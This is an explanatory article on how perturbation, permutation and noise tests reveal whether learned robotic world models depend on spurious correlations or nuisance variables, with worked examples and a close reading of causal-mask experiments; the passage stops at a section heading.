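# Testing Whether Learned World Models Rely on Spurious Correlations: Perturbation and Noise Tests

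## World models, spurious correlations and interventions

A world model is a learned model that predicts future states or observations of an environment, usually from the current state and an action. Roboticists want such models so that a machine can predict the results of actions before it carries any of them out. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s, when engineers mostly wrote the predictive equations or simulators by hand.

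Because a world model learns from data, it can predict well by relying on something that merely accompanied the real cause in that data. Its predictions can then fail when the two no longer occur together. Perturbation and noise tests check for this reliance. The researcher changes one input, or one feature of the environment, leaves the rest alone, and measures the effect on the predictions.

### The parts of a world model

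The model itself has two components, an encoder and a dynamics predictor. The encoder turns an observation, typically a camera image, into a latent state, a list of numbers far shorter than the list of pixels. The dynamics predictor takes the latent state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next latent state, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$. If the environment provides its variables directly, such as a door's angle in degrees, no encoder is needed and the dynamics predictor works on those variables.

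A planner then uses the model to choose actions. One common planner, the cross-entropy method, samples many random action sequences, runs the dynamics predictor forward along each, and scores the predicted futures against the goal. It then samples new sequences close to the best few and repeats the process. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first actions of the best sequence and plans again from its new state. The planner scores sequences using only the predictor's output, so a wrong prediction can lead to a bad action.

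Training needs recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the robot's action in that state and the state that followed. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights until the predicted next states are close to the recorded ones, often in squared distance. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the recorded actions, such as a person with a joystick, a script, a random generator or an expert controller. It matters because it determines which actions appear in which states.

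Resani and Shi (2026) point out in *Do-JEPA* that the log records what happened next, whereas planning depends on what would happen under each action the robot could take. The two differ when something that the action does not control varies together with the outcome. A model can then fit the log while relying on the wrong variable to predict the outcome.

### Two doors and a clock

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a scene containing a robot, two doors it can open, and a clock on the wall. Door A's next angle depends on its current angle and the robot's action. The clock and door B's angle have no effect on it, so they are nuisance variables for predicting door A, although door B's angle is still needed to predict door B.

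A dense model is a dynamics predictor that may use every state variable and the action to predict every variable, so its inputs for predicting door A include the clock reading. Suppose the log covers a week in which the robot pushed door A every morning at nine and at no other time. "The door opens when the robot pushes it" and "the door opens at nine" both fit this log perfectly, as does any blend of the two. The training objective does not penalise using the clock reading, so training does not favour the first rule over the others. A model that learns a blend will mispredict the first push at three in the afternoon.

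That week, the robot's timetable produced a spurious correlation between the clock and the door, meaning a statistical association in the training data between an outcome and a variable that does not cause it. A dense model can come to depend on the clock even without a spurious correlation. If the robot had pushed at random hours, training on a finite log would still tend to leave a small weight on the clock reading. That weight may do no visible harm while readings stay in their usual range, but throw off the prediction for door A when a reading falls outside it. Wang and colleagues describe this problem using clock times, or angles of door B, that never occurred in training. They call a model's use of a variable that has no bearing on the outcome an unnecessary dependence, whether or not a spurious correlation led to it.

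In a harder case, a caretaker locks door A at six every evening and no sensor reports the lock. The clock still doesn't move anything, but it now gives the model information about the lock that it can't get elsewhere. Until the caretaker changes his hours, a model that uses the clock will predict better than one that doesn't, no matter how much data the robot gathers in that building. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) calls this sort of reliance "a feature, not a bug", because ignoring such associations would waste useful information unless the model is required to avoid them.

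A masked model predicts each variable only from the inputs judged to be its causes, so it cannot rely on a spurious correlation with any other input. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small network first turns each state variable, and the action, into a feature vector. To block an input, the model sets every entry of that input's vector to minus infinity. It then combines the vectors by taking the largest entry at each position, so a blocked input never contributes. A final network predicts the target variable from the result. If the clock is blocked when the model predicts door A, the prediction is the same whatever the clock shows.

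Someone still has to decide what to block. The method of Wang and colleagues compares predictions of variable $j$ with and without access to variable $i$, and averages the difference over the data:

$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right]$$

The numerator uses the action and the whole state, while the denominator leaves out variable $i$. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is zero if variable $i$ adds no information beyond the other inputs, and the method keeps the variable only when the value reaches a small threshold. Wang and colleagues prove that a true dependence of this kind indicates a cause, assuming, among other things, that the state includes everything relevant. The hidden lock breaks that assumption, so the clock would wrongly pass the test. The test also fails under the strict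 nine o'clock timetable, because the clock and the push each predict the outcome without the other, so both score zero. Only a log with pushes at other hours can separate them, which is one reason Wang and colleagues want data collection to cover as many state-action pairs as possible.

Masking also doesn't help when every variable affects every other. Wang and colleagues give the example of five blocks of different weights on a small grid. Heavy blocks push light ones, but a light block against the wall stops a heavy one, so each block's position affects all the others and the correct masked model is the dense one. A wrong mask can be worse than none. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared correct, estimated, deliberately corrupted and fully open masks, and found that a wrong structure misled the model, while an open mask only gave up a possible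 benefit.

### What counts as spurious

Statisticians usually define a spurious correlation in causal terms. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe it as a non-causal association that arises by chance or through a third variable. They give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon affects both, so they are correlated, but holding back the tide would not darken the sky. The correlation is still dependable enough that a forecaster could reasonably use it, so a correlation that is spurious in the causal sense can be useful for prediction.

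Machine-learning researchers often use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang read a sample of the literature and found few papers that relied on a causal definition. Many researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held in new data, whether a person would have used it, or whether using it caused social harm. The causal definition is more useful for world models because a planner's actions change the environment, and those changes can break a correlation that held under passive observation.

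*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how a dataset was sampled. Moonlight and tides are an example of the first kind. The correlation in the nine o'clock pushes came from sampling, so a different behaviour policy would have removed it.

### Why low error on held-out data proves little

The standard way to check a learned model is to set aside a random part of the data before training and measure the model's error on that part afterwards. These held-out data are in-distribution, meaning they were generated and sampled in the same way as the training data. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data in how they were generated or how they were sampled.

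In a toy experiment from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network passed the standard check, easily classifying new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, size and position all give the right answer on data with that layout, so no amount of such data can distinguish the three rules.

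In the door example, too, a random tenth of the week's log contains the same nine o'clock pushes as the other nine tenths, so a model that predicts from the clock does as well on it as one that predicts from the robot's arm. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, where dense and masked models predicted about equally well on familiar states but not on unfamiliar ones. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately produces such differences by training several models that perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. It concludes that validation on familiar data is not a reliable way to choose among them, but cautions that a good out-of-distribution score may also come about by accident.

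Data can be out of distribution even when each value in it is familiar, because the combination of values may be new. The clock showed three in the afternoon every day that week, and the robot pushed the door every day, but it never pushed the door at three. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests world models on such combinations, where each state variable and each action stays within its familiar range but their pairing is rare in the training data. The paper points out that predictors which agree everywhere on the training data may still disagree on new pairings. A log from an expert controller omits many pairings because an expert rarely takes actions that serve no purpose.

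### Observing a variable and setting it

What would expose the clock-watching model is someone moving the hands of the clock. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this idea a formal footing by separating the observation of a value from the act of setting it. Kaddour and colleagues explain the difference with his example of a farm. The season affects both how long the farmer runs the sprinkler and how much it rains, and sprinkler and rain together determine how slippery the pavement is. Write $d$ for the sprinkler's running time, $r$ for rain and $s$ for slipperiness. Then

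$$p(s \mid d) = \sum_r p(s \mid d, r)\, p(r \mid d), \qquad p(s \mid \mathrm{do}(d)) = \sum_r p(s \mid d, r)\, p(r).$$

The left-hand formula describes days on which the sprinkler happened to run for time $d$. If the farmer waters mostly in dry months, those days had little rain, and $p(r \mid d)$ reflects that. The right-hand formula describes what happens if someone sets the sprinkler to $d$ regardless of season. The running time is then independent of the weather, so rain keeps its ordinary distribution.

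The pressure gauge on an espresso machine's boiler predicts the pressure inside very well, but forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure. Similarly, the wall clock predicts whether the door is locked, but changing the clock does not lock or unlock the door.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, or changes how it is generated, while leaving the environment's other mechanisms alone. We can learn about door A by moving the clock's hands only if the hinge, the lock and the robot's motors all work as before. This condition rests on what Kaddour and colleagues call the principle of independent mechanisms, the assumption that intervening on one variable changes only that variable's mechanism.

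A robot's recorded actions usually depend on the state, so they are not true interventions even though the robot performed them. Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to the very ill and cheap ones to the nearly well. Even if the treatments work equally well, the records will link the expensive ones to poor outcomes. An expert controller also chooses its actions in response to the situation, so a model that observes only part of the situation can misestimate the effects of those actions.

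Interventions may be hard or soft. A hard intervention fixes a variable's value so that its usual causes no longer affect it, as when someone stops a clock at three. A soft intervention changes how the value is generated but lets those causes keep affecting it, as when the clock runs ten minutes fast or its hands wobble around the right time. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) classes the complete knockout of a gene as a hard intervention and gene silencing as a soft one. In *SCOUT* (2026), a method for working out causal graphs from experiments, soft interventions include shifting the mean or scaling the variance of a variable's noise term, which is the part of its ordinary variation that its listed causes do not explain.

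Papers differ on what counts as a "hard" or "soft" intervention. If a researcher replaces the clock reading with a random draw from its usual range, *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) would count the intervention as hard, because the draw removes every influence on the clock. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) calls the same operation soft, because the new value is not a constant. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats a hard intervention as a special case of a soft one, in which the new mechanism always returns the same value. It is therefore better to compare experiments by what the researcher did to the variable than by the label.

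### Noise that tests and noise that trains

Researchers add noise to world models at two stages, for different purposes, and similar wording can hide the difference.

At test time the model's weights are fixed, so adding noise measures its behavior without changing the model. The researcher adds random numbers to the clock reading, or slightly changes the action, and compares the new predictions with the old ones or with what the environment actually does.

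The other kind of noise is added during data collection. The robot follows its behaviour policy, but random jitter on each action makes it push a little harder or a little further left than the policy would have. Provided the log stores the action the robot actually carried out, every transition remains a true record of the environment. The log also covers more actions around each state, so the model has a better chance of learning how the action affects what happens next. Other methods have the same aim but don't use plain jitter. For example, *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) proposes collecting data actively, with a reward computed from the data themselves.

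A single experiment can use disturbances in both training and testing. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) trained one of their dynamics predictors on expert actions with added Gaussian noise. They then tested all of their predictors by perturbing the action and comparing the predicted change with the simulator's. Their label "noise-injected" refers only to the first predictor's training data, since every predictor went through the perturbation test. Training with a disturbance can also interfere with a later test that uses it, because the disturbance is no longer unfamiliar to the model.

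## What a perturbation test has to show

Suppose a researcher moves the hands of the wall clock from three to nine and leaves everything else in the room alone. The model had predicted that door A would stay shut, and now it predicts that the door will open. It is tempting to say that the model has learned a spurious correlation between the clock and the door. The result supports a narrower claim, and only if three premises hold:

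1. In the environment, the clock does not affect door A.
2. The researcher changed the clock and nothing else.
3. The model's prediction for door A changed.

Therefore the model's prediction for door A depends on the clock, and the dependence is unnecessary.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough to establish the dependence, but they could equally show that the model depends on the robot's arm, which it ought to use. Premise 1 adds that the dependence is unnecessary. Measuring the model cannot show this, so it has to come from knowledge of the environment, such as the simulator's code.

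Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. In the stress tests they study, someone alters a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. The test measures the predicted label, but the intuition behind it concerns the true label. One of their examples is a model that predicts how many "helpful" votes a product review will get. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction. This may not be a fault, because an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, which readers do find more helpful. In that case sentiment affects the votes and premise 1 is false.

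Premise 2 is easiest to satisfy in a simulator. Resani and Shi save the simulator's full state, including that of its random-number generator, and found that replaying a run from that point reproduced it exactly. They also build "context twins", pairs of observations with the same physical state and action but a different context, such as a different pattern drawn into the image. Any difference between the model's predicted effects for the twins must come from the context. Researchers rarely have such pairs outside a simulator. For example, nobody can observe how a reviewer would have written the same review in another mood. Veitch and colleagues therefore check statistical consequences of invariance in ordinary data instead, and they warn that a model can satisfy those without being invariant.

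Premise 3 needs care when a model draws its predictions at random, because two runs on identical inputs will differ. The researcher has to use the same random numbers in both runs, or average over enough draws to separate the clock's effect from chance.

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a variable $Z$ if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the input that would have occurred had $Z$ been set to $z$. One pair of values that changes the prediction is enough to refute invariance, but one pair that leaves it unchanged is only weak evidence for invariance, because the model may respond to other values. For example, a model that reacts only when a clock shows nine will not change its prediction when the researcher moves the clock from two to three.

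### What the result leaves open

Two further conclusions often get attached to a changed prediction, and each needs evidence of its own.

Perturbing the clock can't by itself show that a model's dependence on it came from a correlation in the training data. A dense model can come to use the clock without such a correlation, as the door example showed, and moving the clock's hands gives the same kind of result in either case. To find the origin, a researcher has to change the training. They can train the same kind of model twice, once on a log where the clock and the pushes go together and once on a log where they don't, then perturb the clock for both models. If only the first model reacts, the correlation probably caused the dependence.

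Some researchers instead reverse the correlation at test time. Resani and Shi do this in a synthetic system whose nuisance variables had a correlation of 0.95 with the action during training. Reversal usefully targets a particular association, but a model that learned to use those variables for some other reason would also lose accuracy, so reversal alone doesn't show why the model depends on them.

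It also helps to train more than one model on each log. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) shows that a variable can be important to one model and unimportant to another that predicts almost equally well. A perturbation result therefore describes the particular trained model tested.

A reaction to the clock also doesn't show that the model lacks the causal structure, in this case the link from the push to the door. The model may use the clock and the push together, and nothing so far has tested its response to the push.

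### Staying put and moving by the right amount

A full test therefore has two requirements. When a nuisance variable changes, the prediction should stay put. When a cause changes, the prediction should move by the right amount. Write $c$ for the causes, $n$ for the nuisance variables, $y(c)$ for the true outcome and $\hat{y}(c, n)$ for the model's prediction. The requirements are then

$$\hat{y}(c, n') = \hat{y}(c, n), \qquad \hat{y}(c', n) - \hat{y}(c, n) = y(c') - y(c).$$

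The left-hand equation expresses stability and the right-hand one expresses responsiveness. A test for unnecessary dependence should require stability, but this requirement can reduce accuracy, as in the hidden lock example. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) points out that strict invariance rules out models that use a nuisance variable to interpret the rest of the input better.

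Researchers who evaluate video models have arrived at much the same pair of requirements. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) recommends generating twin sequences that diverge at one point, for example with an object pushed in one and left alone in the other. A valid model should produce a different and sensible outcome for each, without artifacts in unrelated parts of the scene. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes sensitivity to interventions among the capabilities that distinguish a world model from a generic predictor, because a planner can't use a model to choose between actions if it predicts the same future for all of them.

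Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored the two requirements separately in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*. They built 50 simulated scenes in which one event sets off the next, such as a collision that knocks an object into another, and made 2,832 variants by deleting, moving or resizing one object or changing its mass. The simulator shows what should happen in each original and variant, and the video model generates its own version of both. The Effect score measures whether motion appears or disappears in the generated videos where the intervention should make it do so. The Preserve score measures whether motion common to both simulator runs also appears in both generated videos. A difference between the two generated videos is not enough, because a model could change everything whenever anything changes. The nine image-to-video models they tested had trouble with both requirements.

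Resani and Shi measured both the accuracy of the effects that latent world models predict and the sensitivity of those effects to context. They trained models to predict the difference between two simulator runs that start from the same state and differ only in the action, and compared them with a control trained on the same runs as ordinary examples. On three benchmarks of simulated robot manipulation, the paired training lowered the error in predicted effects by about 20% under changed physics and cut their sensitivity to context by 66%. The 20% figure covers only pairs where the manipulated object moved. This restriction matters because a model that always predicts "no change" would score very well on pairs where nothing happens.

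### Four predictors

A small example shows how one of the two requirements can be met without the other. Let $s_1$ be how hard the robot pushes, and let $s_2$ be the reading on a gauge that has no effect on anything. The gauge happened to match the push in every training sample, so $s_2 = s_1$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 after rescaling, and the outcome equals $s_1$. Each predictor is a weighted sum, $\hat{y} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2$.

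The training error is $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2$, so any two weights that add up to one fit the data perfectly. Permutation randomly shuffles the gauge readings between samples, so $s_2$ keeps the same spread of values but is no longer related to $s_1$. The mean squared error becomes $(1 - w_1)^2 + w_2^2$. To test responsiveness, the researcher changes $s_1$ by some amount and holds $s_2$ fixed. The true outcome changes by that amount and the prediction changes by $w_1$ times that amount, so the relative error of the predicted change is $|1 - w_1|$. The last test sets the gauge to values around 5, far above the usual training values and again unrelated to the push.

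| Weights on $s_1$, $s_2$ | Training error | Error after permuting $s_2$ | Relative error of predicted change when $s_1$ changes | Error with $s_2$ at mean 5, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 27 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Permutation separates the top three predictors, which are indistinguishable on the training data. After permutation, the (0.5, 0.5) predictor's output includes only half of the push, which adds 0.25 to its error, and half of an unrelated number, which adds another 0.25. The (0, 1) predictor has twice the error of one that always answers zero.

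The (0, 0) predictor always answers zero, so its error is 1 both before and after permutation, and changing the gauge never affects its output. It is therefore as stable as the correct predictor, and only the responsiveness test shows that it ignores its inputs.

In the opposite case, a fifth predictor with weights (1, 0.1) has learned the push correctly but also depends slightly on the gauge. When the push changes and the gauge doesn't, its predicted change is exactly right, because the gauge adds the same amount to the predictions before and after, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. Resani and Shi note this cancellation in their own measure. It is exact when the context only adds something to the prediction, but not when the context changes how the model responds to the state.

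More surprisingly, permutation doesn't raise this predictor's error either. The error is 0.01 on the training data and 0.01 after the swap. A formula from Fisher and colleagues explains why. For a linear model with squared error, permuting $s_2$ raises the error by

$$2\,\left[\mathrm{Cov}(y, s_2)\, w_2 - w_1\, \mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2)\, w_2\right],$$

where $y$ is the outcome. Both covariances equal 1 here, so the rise is $2 w_2 (1 - w_1)$. That gives 0, 0.5, 2 and 0 for the four predictors in the table, and 0 for the fifth because $w_1 = 1$. Its individual predictions do move, by a mean square of 0.02. This is why premise 3 speaks of a changed prediction rather than a higher error. A rise in error is good evidence that the prediction moved, but without a rise it may have moved all the same. The error can even fall. Fisher and colleagues mention a model that treats a variable as positively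 correlated with the outcome when the true correlation is negative, and scrambling that variable can help such a model.

Retraining without the gauge would not show whether an existing predictor uses it. A new predictor trained on $s_1$ alone reaches zero error, so the outcome can be predicted without the gauge, but the (0, 1) predictor uses only the gauge. Fisher and colleagues point out that, in general, such a comparison involves two models and so doesn't measure how much either relies on the variable.

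### Permutation and range shift

In the table, the (0.5, 0.5) predictor has an error of 0.5 after permutation and 6.75 when the gauge reads around 5. Its weight on the gauge is 0.5 in both tests, and the error is larger in the second because the researcher moved the gauge further.

Fisher and colleagues describe permutation as noise that makes a variable completely uninformative about the outcome without changing the variable's own distribution. The model therefore still receives gauge readings of the same size as those in its training data. A researcher can shuffle the readings once, or reduce the effect of chance by pairing each sample's reading with the remaining values of every other sample and averaging the errors.

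A range shift sets the variable to values never seen in training, which adds a second source of error. The error of 6.75 is the sum of 0.5 from breaking the link between gauge and push and 6.25 from moving the gauge's average from 0 to 5. If the researcher had kept the link and added 5 to every reading, the error would have been 6.25. With an average of 10 and no link, it would have been 25.5. We can rank two models by their errors under range shift only if both faced the same shift, and even then the ranking may change with the size of the shift if the models aren't linear. A neural network's output far outside its training range depends on how it happens to extrapolate, which the training data does little to determine.

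Still, range shift can reveal small dependences that permutation misses. The (1, 0.1) predictor's error rises from 0.01 to 0.26 when the gauge reads around 5. If the real gauge might show such readings, 0.26 is the relevant error for the robot's operator.

Adding random noise to a variable's current value lies between the two. If the researcher adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each gauge reading, the error of the (0.5, 0.5) predictor becomes $0.25\sigma^2$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ the error is 0.0025, which is easy to overlook, because the noisy reading still tracks the push closely. With $\sigma = 10$ it is 25, and most readings are far outside the familiar range, so the noise has become a range shift. A report that a model "withstood noise" is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the size of the noise relative to the variable's ordinary spread.

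Permutation can still create unfamiliar combinations, such as a hard push with the gauge reading of a gentle one, and some of these might be impossible in the world. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that swaps values only between samples whose other variables agree. In the gauge example, samples with equal pushes have equal readings, so the swaps change nothing and even the (0, 1) predictor performs as well as before. Conditional permutation measures reliance on information that only the gauge provides. Here there is none, so the test can't detect a model that reads the gauge in place of the push.

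### A score that needs both

*PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) combines stability and responsiveness into a single score and checks what happens when one of them is left out. It tests robot policies, which take camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint readings and output an action, whereas a world model predicts what an action will do. We therefore can't use its failure rates to estimate how often world models fail. But the scoring problem is the same, because in both cases the researcher edits an input and observes the output.

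Their GroundFscore uses two kinds of edit. A null edit leaves the correct action unchanged, such as adding an object away from the arm's path. A causal edit changes the correct action by a known amount, such as naming a different object in the instruction. The spurious response $R$ is the average change in the policy's action after null edits, relative to the size of the correct action. The sensitivity $S$ is the fraction of the required change that the policy makes after causal edits. Both are limited to values between 0 and 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of $S$ and $1 - R$:

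$$\mathrm{GF} = \frac{2S(1 - R)}{S + (1 - R)}.$$

A harmonic mean is high only if both terms are high. A policy that ignores its input is perfectly stable ($R = 0$), but it also has $S = 0$, so it scores zero. The (0, 0) predictor would score zero for the same reason. If a null edit resets the gauge to 0, the (0.5, 0.5) predictor has $R = 0.5$ and $S = 0.5$, and scores 0.5.

Liu and colleagues computed the score on 100 observations held out of training, using the same random noise for the edited and unedited inputs. They found the required change for a causal edit by recording an expert twice from the same state, under the original and edited conditions, and taking the difference between the actions.

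They also ran the policies on a real two-armed robot that had to put a named object into a named container. The arm tended to move toward objects close to its wrist camera, whatever the instruction named. They compared a standard fine-tuned policy, a policy without the wrist camera, and one trained with their own method. That method pastes extra objects into the wrist-camera images, uses more detailed instructions, and adds relabelled recordings of random and failed movements.

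| Policy | Picked the distractor | Picked the instructed object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 68% | 88% | 42% |
| No wrist camera | 12% | 48% | 26% |
| PerturBot training | 20% | 90% | 84% |

The policy without a wrist camera is the best of the three when judged by distraction alone. But removing the camera reduces distraction by taking away something the robot needs, and the policy then finds the instructed object in fewer than half of the trials. The GroundFscore for visual edits ranks the policies more sensibly, with 0.16 for the policy without a wrist camera, 0.28 for standard fine-tuning and 0.62 for PerturBot training.

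Liu and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted how often a policy would fail on the robot in trials designed to trigger shortcuts. Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with avoiding failure, compared with 0.44 for stability alone and 0.38 for responsiveness alone. Stability alone also ranked the policy without a wrist camera above the standard one. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.49 to 0.86 for GroundFscore and 0.09 to 0.69 for stability. All 36 policies also came from one base model. GroundFscore's advantage over either measure alone is fairly convincing, but the size of that advantage could easily differ in other settings.

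The score misses two kinds of error, which matters if it is applied to world models. Because $S$ stops at 1, a policy that moves twice as far as it should still gets the maximum score for responsiveness. The formula also counts only movement in the required direction, so sideways movement doesn't lower the score. In the gauge example, a predictor with weights (2, −1) fits the training data perfectly and overreacts to every push by a factor of two, yet its $S$ is 1. A simulator can supply the true change after an intervention, so a test of a world model can measure the error of the predicted change directly. The Action Perturbation metric of Gaggar and colleagues does this for changes to the action.

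## Changing state variables that should not matter

A simulator's programmers choose its causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Wang and colleagues tested their masked model in two simulators whose graphs they knew. They trained several dynamics predictors on the same data, set the nuisance variables to values that never occurred in training, and checked whether predictions of the other variables got worse.

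### Ten objects and a robot arm

The chemical environment contains ten objects. Each has an x position, a y position and one of five colours, which makes 30 state variables. An action sets the colour of one object, so there are 50 possible actions. Each object downstream of that one in the causal graph then takes a new colour in turn, drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the latest colours of its parents, the objects whose arrows point to it.

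Positions do not affect how the colours change. At every step the simulator redraws the positions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.0001, regardless of the colours and the action, so they are nuisance variables for predicting colours.

Wang and colleagues used three graphs. In the chain, each object affects only the next one. In the full graph, each object affects every object after it. In the collider, several objects affect a common one. The dependencies a dynamics predictor has to learn differ slightly from the arrows in these graphs. In the chain, an object changes colour only if the action sets it or if its parent changes in the same step. In the second case the parent's new colour matters, but the state before the action contains only the old one, so the parent's current colour doesn't help to predict the object's next colour. In the full graph, an object can have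 several parents, and some may keep their colours while another changes, so their current colours do help.

The second environment is a simulated robot arm at a table with three cubes. The robot can move the red cube, but not the green cube, which is fixed, or the blue cube, which drifts at random. Three markers also drift. They cannot interact with anything, so they are nuisance variables for predicting the hand, the gripper and the cubes. The green and blue cubes are not nuisance variables, because they can block the arm, although they rarely do. The state has 23 numbers, covering the hand's position, two gripper joints and the coordinates of the cubes and markers.

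### Finding the mask

The mask comes from the conditional mutual information test, which compares predictions made with and without a given variable. Training a separate network for every pair of variables would take about $d^2$ networks for $d$ state variables. Wang and colleagues need only $d$, because they train one network per predicted variable and hide different inputs from it. During training they maximise

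$$\sum_j \left[\log \hat{p}(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t) + \log \hat{p}(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t) + \log \hat{p}(s^j_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{PA}_j)\right].$$

The first term trains the model to predict variable $j$ from all inputs. The second trains it to predict $j$ with one randomly chosen variable $i$ hidden. The third trains it to predict $j$ from only $\mathrm{PA}_j$, the causes inferred so far. The researchers include this third term in one update out of ten because that made training more stable. The first two predictions give the ratio that the test needs, which the researchers average over data held out of training.

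Because the test uses an average, it can miss a real cause that matters only occasionally. Suppose hiding the green cube's position halves the probability the model gives to the right outcome, but only in the 2% of steps when the gripper hits the cube. The average log ratio is then $0.02 \times \log 2$, or about 0.014. With a threshold of 0.02, the test would not count the cube's position as a cause.

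Each accuracy below is the share of possible arrows that the method classified correctly. The penalised model is an earlier method that also learns a mask, but by adding a penalty for each input it uses.

| Environment | Conditional mutual information | Penalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0% | 99.4% |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Chemical, full | 99.1% | 97.7% |
| Manipulation | 90.2% | 84.4% |

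The manipulation scores are inflated because most of the 552 possible arrows don't exist. In that environment, 98% of the arrows that the conditional mutual information test found were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones. These figures imply that about a quarter of the possible arrows are real, so a method that found no arrows would score about 75%.

Wang and colleagues also chose each run's final threshold by searching for the one that best matched the true graph. They did the same for the penalised model, so the comparison is fair. But researchers could not choose the threshold this way in an environment whose true graph is unknown, and both methods would probably do worse there.

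### Positions never seen in training

Wang and colleagues ran their main test on 5,000 transitions. They replaced the objects' positions in the chemical environment, and the markers' positions in the manipulation environment, with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. They scored only variables that do not depend on the replaced ones, so a model without unnecessary dependence should do as well as before.

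The masked model kept nearly all of its accuracy at unseen positions, while the dense models lost much of theirs, even though they had matched it on familiar states. The paper reports losses of 60 to 90% for the dense models in some complex environments. These figures probably refer to colour accuracy, since the manipulation scores are log-likelihoods, for which percentages mean little. A uniform guess among five colours is right 20% of the time, so a model that starts near 97% accuracy and loses four fifths of it is no better than guessing.

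The paper gives exact accuracies for one comparison, on the collider graph. The masked model scored 97.3% on both familiar and unfamiliar states, while Neural Production Systems, which predicts each variable from only one other, fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. It chooses that one input according to the current state, and Wang and colleagues suggest that an out-of-range variable can lead it to choose the wrong one. So a model that uses few inputs can still fail if a nuisance variable influences which ones it uses.

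The most informative dense model in the experiment has the same architecture as the masked one but hides no inputs, so its losses can't be due to a different kind of network. The manipulation environment also provided an accidental check, because one of the three masked models wrongly kept a marker as an input. Its performance dropped a little at unseen marker positions, as expected if the test detects unnecessary dependence.

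### Dependence without a correlation

Wang and colleagues attribute the dense models' losses to spurious correlations. This explanation is doubtful in the chemical environment, because the simulator draws positions independently of colours and actions. A model could have learned only chance associations between them from the 100,000 training transitions.

Because the simulator draws every position independently at random for each sample, permuting positions between samples would not change the data's distribution. An ordinary held-out test is therefore already a permutation test here, and the dense models passed it, failing only under range shift.

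Training positions have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the main test used $\sigma = 1000$, which is 100,000 times as large. Suppose a network adds $w$ times a position to the score it gives a colour. With $w = 0.1$, the position typically moves the score by 0.001 during training. Like the small weight on the clock reading, this does no visible harm. At $\sigma = 1000$, the same weight moves the score by about 100, which can easily give the wrong colour the highest score. A leftover weight and poor extrapolation are therefore enough to explain the failure.

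Results at smaller shifts fit this explanation. One of the dense models, a graph neural network that passes information between all pairs of variables, performed about as well as the masked model at $\sigma = 100$ on the collider graph and at $\sigma = 10$ on the other two graphs. Even $\sigma = 10$ is a thousand times the training spread. A dense model can evidently learn to give the positions very little weight, and a single test at $\sigma = 1000$ would not show this.

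Oddly, two other dense models predicted more accurately further ahead on the collider graph at $\sigma = 1$. Wang and colleagues think the models predicted ordinary positions for the next step, so later predictions started from familiar inputs again. If so, the extreme values themselves caused the errors. The models didn't recover at larger $\sigma$.

The manipulation test is less extreme. During training, each marker stayed within 0.35 of the table's centre in one direction and 0.5 in the other, while the test used $\sigma = 1$. About a tenth of the draws for a marker would fall within its training range, but all three markers would do so only about once in a thousand draws. A learned correlation is also more plausible here, because the policy that collected the data received the whole state, including the markers, and its actions could vary with them. The graph neural network did badly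 at $\sigma = 1$ in this environment, but we can't tell from this test whether a correlation or poor extrapolation was responsible.

### Why the penalised model failed too

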